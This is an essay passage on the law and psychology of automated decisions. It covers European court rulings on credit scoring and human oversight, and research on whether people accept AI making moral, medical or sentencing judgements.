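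The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22, the EU's restriction on fully automated decisions. The agency may then calculate the score only if one of the article's exceptions applies.

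The court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A 12 per cent risk of default is just a prediction when a loan officer weighs it with other facts, but if every lender refuses at 12 per cent, whoever calculates the figure has settled the application. In Moor's terms, the agency then has some of the power to decide, although nobody formally gave it any.

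The CJEU extended this protection in 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must receive an explanation that lets her understand the decision and challenge it.

National courts have since disagreed about how an applicant can prove that a lender relied on a score. A regional court in Bavaria sided with the applicant in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presuming that a company that pays for scores relies on them unless someone shows otherwise. Two months later, the appeal court in Nuremberg was stricter in OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a notice that it intended to dismiss a man's appeal. A credit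 agency had told three banks that he was a "very critical risk" with a less than 4 per cent chance of meeting his obligations, but the court still required him to prove that the score had determined a particular refusal.

OLG Nürnberg reasoned that lenders also consider an applicant's income and assets, which the agency didn't know, and his record of missed payments, which it reported separately from the score. This is a sensible description of how a careful bank works, but an applicant can't see whether his bank was careful, so the rule makes him prove something only the bank knows. The court replied that the agency didn't know either, and that Article 22 also binds the bank. In July 2025 the appeal court in Munich also required applicants to show that the score had at least been decisive in their own case (OLG München, 2025).

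Austria's highest administrative court reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and the country's data protection authority later ordered the credit agency to give him an explanation. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal, reasoning that such scores were a decisive factor in how companies dealt with their customers. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the higher court set aside that judgment because the lower court had not identified an actual decision that the score had influenced, and the possibility of one was not enough.

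Another Austrian case concerned whether staff really had the final say. The public employment service, AMS, had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The data protection authority objected that only internal guidelines, which did not bind the service, gave advisers the final say, and that some advisers might follow the program alone (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). After the higher court sent the case back, a federal court ruled for AMS in September 2025. The court found that advisers had kept full authority over decisions (Eurofound, 2025). By then AMS had deleted the data and abandoned the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

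### What makes oversight real

OLG Nürnberg held that the person must take responsibility for the decision in substance, not just be formally involved. She must have the information and skill to do so, although she may limit her review to picking out implausible results. Research suggests that she also needs enough time, a real ability to refuse and some way of learning about her mistakes. The evidence is better for some of these conditions than for others.

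Nobody can review a file in 1.2 seconds, and the Patriot crews who had 15 seconds to veto a launch often couldn't check the target. The evidence is mixed on whether more time helps in less extreme cases. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts dropped a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. A bank that gives its loan officers ten minutes per file instead of two may therefore gain little if they have no other information to look at.

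The evidence for independent information is stronger. Agarwal's radiologists became more accurate when they could read the patient's history, which the AI had not seen, even though the AI's predictions did not help them on average. The Dane County judge held a hearing, whereas judges in a related trial in four Utah counties, described in *Triage Score* (2026), decided from files alone. They had the charges, a police statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in some cases, the risk score. A judge with only this material has much less evidence to contradict the score.

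It also helps if people form their own view before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with designs that only explained the AI's advice, but they liked the most effective designs least. Employers may therefore be tempted to drop them.

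Staff need the right to refuse a recommendation, but they might not use it. Polish job centres had a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined the help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed the program's choice in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The program can't have been that accurate about people's needs, so the clerks probably lacked the time, confidence or information to disagree.

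People who do refuse a recommendation often make things worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) that managers who overruled a job test more often ended up with employees who left sooner. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better. These studies are a reason to find out who overrules well before giving everyone the same freedom to do so. They don't justify removing that freedom, because somebody has to be able to stop a program when it fails unexpectedly.

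Feedback might teach people when to reject a recommendation. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether they had been right. People did better overall, but wrong advice still reduced their accuracy. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed. Real decisions often provide much less feedback. For example, a loan officer never learns whether an applicant she turned down would have repaid.

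An employer can partly replace the missing feedback by testing its staff with planted mistakes. Airports do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A bank could insert 50 recommendations a year that it knows are wrong, tell the loan officer afterwards which ones they were, and cancel any decision based on them before it reached an applicant. If she caught 20, the bank would know that her review stopped about 40 per cent of mistakes like these. It would also have to insert sound recommendations and count how many she rejected, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 mistakes.

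## Which judgements people call uniquely human, and whether that changes

A loan officer may reject a program's recommendation because she has caught its mistakes before, or because she thinks no machine should judge people. Better programs might overcome the first objection but might not overcome the second, which applies to any machine, however well it judges. Surveys and experiments can help show which reason people have, but not whether they are right.

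### A hundred uses of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults how acceptable they found 100 ways of using or treating AI. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. The scale ran from 1, completely unacceptable, to 7, completely acceptable, so 4 was neutral. Each person rated 12 items, which means that about 70 people rated each one. These are some of the averages:

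| Use of AI | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |
| Acting as judge in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 |
| Giving medical advice that someone relies on without asking a professional | 2.98 |
| Being someone's main source of mental health support | 3.14 |
| Giving emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 |
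| Making employees' work schedules | 5.70 |
| Helping with office emails and meeting summaries | 5.88 |

Nuclear weapons came last of all 100 items. Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy came first, at 6.01.

Sentencing, medical advice and therapy all fall on the unacceptable side when the machine works alone or takes the main role. But a low rating doesn't always mean people think a judgement is uniquely human. Participants rated a romantic relationship with a robot at 1.89, about the same as AI sentencing, even though a romance doesn't require the robot to reach a verdict on anyone.

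Participants also ticked whether each item was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. The shares of people who ticked these five features predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70 per cent. For the 40 uses of AI by organisations, the equation that fitted best was:

rating = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A

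Each letter in the equation is the share of people who ticked a feature. For AI sentencing, the shares were 0.91 for risky (R), 0.20 for beneficial (B), 0.39 for dishonest (D), 0.50 for unnatural (U) and 0.62 for reducing accountability (A). The equation gives 1.83, close to the actual 1.85.

If nobody had thought AI sentencing risky and the other shares had stayed the same, the predicted rating would rise only to about 3.3, which is still unacceptable. This suggests that proof of safety would not be enough to persuade people to accept it, but the equation describes a pattern across many uses and doesn't show what would happen if people changed their minds about one of them. People who already disliked a use may also have ticked every bad feature on the list. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the features predicted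 only 47 per cent of the variation.

People with more experience of AI gave somewhat higher ratings, and the most familiar uses tended to be the most acceptable. Familiarity may make people more accepting, but people may also avoid the uses they disapprove of. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

### Doubting the machine and denying it authority

The best-known experiments on the two reasons for refusal are in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). Participants preferred human decision makers in driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the acceptability of parole decisions at 3.42 when a committee made them and 1.80 when a computer did. They also thought the computer was less able to think than the committee and had almost no feelings, and these beliefs statistically accounted for part of the gap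 in ratings.

Bigman and Gray then told participants how a decision had turned out. In one story, a child faces permanent paralysis, and either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp chooses an operation that might kill him. He recovers completely. People still rated the decision as more acceptable for the doctor to make (3.43) than for the computer (2.71). This rules out the idea that people object only because they expect a bad result, but a participant could still reasonably doubt HealthComp's ability and think it had been lucky.

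Giving people success rates is a better test. Participants in another experiment chose whether the doctor or HealthComp should decide about the operation:

| Success rate of the doctor's decisions | Success rate of HealthComp's decisions | Participants who chose HealthComp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 75% | 7% |
| 75% | 95% | 72% |

When the success rates were equal, almost everyone chose the doctor, but even a slight preference would be enough to produce that result. Most people didn't want the doctor enough to accept 20 more failures in every 100 cases. The remaining 28 per cent may have objected to a computer having such authority, or they may have doubted that its record would hold for this particular child.

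Proof that the computer performed better had much less effect when people couldn't compare it directly with a doctor. In a version where each participant read about only one decision maker, a 95 per cent success rate didn't make HealthComp significantly more acceptable than a 75 per cent rate. The computer with the better record was rated slightly less acceptable than the doctor with the worse one, though that difference could have been due to chance. A hospital that publishes only its program's success rate may therefore persuade few patients, even if many would choose the program after seeing the doctors' rate beside it.

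Bigman and Gray also offered 100 people a third option, a doctor advised by HealthComp. Sixty-four chose it, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose HealthComp. Most people were willing to have a computer involved as long as a doctor made the final decision. They may have wanted to keep authority with a person, and they may also have expected the doctor and the computer to decide better together. Experiments on such combinations often contradict that expectation.

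Whether people rely on a machine also seems to depend on who would suffer from its mistakes. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes a staged fire alarm in which all 26 participants followed a robot, although half had just watched it guide people badly. But earlier research reviewed in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that people are less willing to delegate a task to a machine when its mistakes would cost someone else money. The 2021 paper concludes that distrust of machines can't be the only reason people refuse to let them make moral decisions. This is plausible, though people might also want more proof of a machine's ability before risking someone else's money than before risking their own.

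### Tasks that seem subjective

People's dislike of machines extends beyond moral decisions. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarised six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, in which people trusted algorithms less with tasks they considered subjective. In a test with online advertisements, people clicked less often on an offer of dating advice from an algorithm than on one from a human adviser. For financial advice, the source made little difference. Castelo and colleagues also reported that evidence of an algorithm's better performance convinced people less when a task seemed subjective.

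However, people's idea of what a task requires could change quickly. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a Facebook advertisement for algorithmic dating advice that drew more clicks when it claimed that studies had shown "objective, quantifiable data" to be the best way to choose a partner. The claim raised readers' trust, although nobody had shown them that the algorithm could find them a suitable partner. People may replace one poorly founded belief about whether a task needs human intuition with another.

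Later work casts doubt on a general aversion to algorithms. Experiments on finance and dating varied whether a person or an algorithm made a decision separately from the decision's benefits and the user's control over it. Participants showed little aversion to the algorithm itself. People have also preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's when estimating someone's weight or forecasting how a song would rank. These tasks are much less serious than a drone strike, so the results don't contradict Bigman and Gray's. They suggest that people respond to the task and to how much control they keep.

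### Enforcing rules that people have set

People are more willing to let a machine enforce moral rules than make them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told participants about companies that had appointed either an AI system or a human executive to check that they followed ethical standards. The AI and the executive had the same training and did the same work. Participants rated a bank 5.24 out of 7 when an AI did the checking and 4.21 when an executive did. They were also less suspicious that the AI had ulterior motives.

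The comparison put the human at a disadvantage, because the description mentioned that the bank paid its executives according to profit, which gave them a reason to overlook violations. A different experiment used a named employee, Everett, and avoided the word "executive". On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the AI would certainly produce more ethical results than Everett, participants gave an average of 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. So people objected less to the AI as an enforcer, but even then they slightly favoured Everett.

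The evidence about motives is also incomplete. In one experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the checker had previously put profit before ethics. If people prefer the AI because it seems to have no selfish motives, this should have removed its advantage, but the advantage stayed about the same. Participants still suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than they suspected the human, so the experiment didn't properly test that explanation.

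These answers resemble Moor's view that computers may serve people's basic values but should not choose them. However, the fictional company's standards clearly defined acceptable treatment of workers, while real rules leave more to judgement. An inspector may have to decide whether a worker who can't leave until she repays a recruitment fee is doing forced labour, and people might want Everett back to make that decision.

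### What people do

People have readily handed some judgements to machines. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) noted that over a billion people used Google Maps and millions of Americans used dating websites whose algorithms looked for possible partners, although people remained reluctant to use algorithms for medical decisions.

Many people now ask chatbots about medical problems. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people a day asked it about health, a category that covers insurance forms as well as symptoms. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). About 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, as had 22 per cent of those aged 18 to 21. Nearly all of those who had asked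 said the advice had helped, though the survey could not check whether it was good.

Personal questions make up a small part of what people ask ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9 per cent of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Users sent about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so that share comes to roughly 340 million. The study counted messages, so it can't show how many people sent them.

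The low ratings in the 2025 survey are compatible with these figures because they concern a different kind of use. Participants disapproved of relying on AI for medical advice without a professional's input. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can still see a doctor and is free to ignore the chatbot's answer. Participants were also slightly positive about emotional support from AI in a crisis, and objected only when it became a person's main source of mental health support. People can therefore use chatbots heavily for advice and oppose AI judges without contradicting themselves.

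What people do isn't always a better guide to their values than what they say. A student who confides in a chatbot at two in the morning may think a therapist would be better but be unable to afford one. Her use of the chatbot shows that she prefers it to no help at that hour, not that she believes therapy doesn't need a person.

### Chess and the retreating line

Defenders of AI often complain that people call a task uniquely human until a machine does it, then decide it never needed real intelligence. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

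Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess".

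This retreat was a reasonable response to evidence. Hofstadter's guess implied that a champion program would be good at other things. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation about poetry or anything else. It showed that great chess doesn't require general intelligence, though many thoughtful people had believed it did.

What a machine's success reveals about a task depends partly on how the machine succeeded. Deep Blue's success did not show that chess is only calculation. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on 10 million games analysed by a conventional chess program. The network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people without searching through sequences of future moves. Playing without search is closer to how the Dreyfus brothers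 thought experts play.

The list of judgements people call uniquely human has shrunk partly because of what "judgement" means. A task stops needing judgement once people agree on a good enough procedure for it, as happened with stock reordering, and people can drop such a task from the list without being prejudiced. But a human grandmaster still needs judgement, because a procedure that only a computer can carry out doesn't help a person playing chess.

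There is some evidence that people also change their views of what makes someone human for weaker reasons. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated qualities they saw as distinctively human as more essential to being human. Reading about a machine's progress doesn't seem a good reason for that change. Still, valuing a quality more is different from denying that a machine has done something. Hofstadter himself said in 2023 that language models were making some of his core beliefs collapse, rather than continuing to redefine what is uniquely human.

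One can tell prejudice from discovery by asking whether a person has a reason that would apply equally to a human. Someone who says chess never needed general intelligence should also stop expecting grandmasters to be wise about politics. Someone who rejects a program's diagnosis because it can't explain itself should be equally wary of a doctor who can't. If they excuse the doctor without a further reason, such as being able to hold the doctor responsible, they probably just dislike machines.

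Chess is a poor guide to what will happen with sentencing, because admitting that Deep Blue played better gave it no power over anyone. Even if people admitted that a program was better at sentencing, someone would still have to give it authority over defendants. Chess players also separate a program's skill from the role they give it. They study with programs that could beat any of them, but ban help from those programs during tournaments, because a tournament is meant to find out which person plays best.

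Someone can admit that a machine judges well and still refuse it authority without retreating from an earlier position. Weizenbaum took this view of computer judges long before any program could plausibly have done the job. The refusal is more suspicious when it comes from someone who had objected only that machines couldn't judge well, and who objects to their authority only once they can. Critics of AI judges could avoid that suspicion by stating now what evidence, if any, would change their minds.
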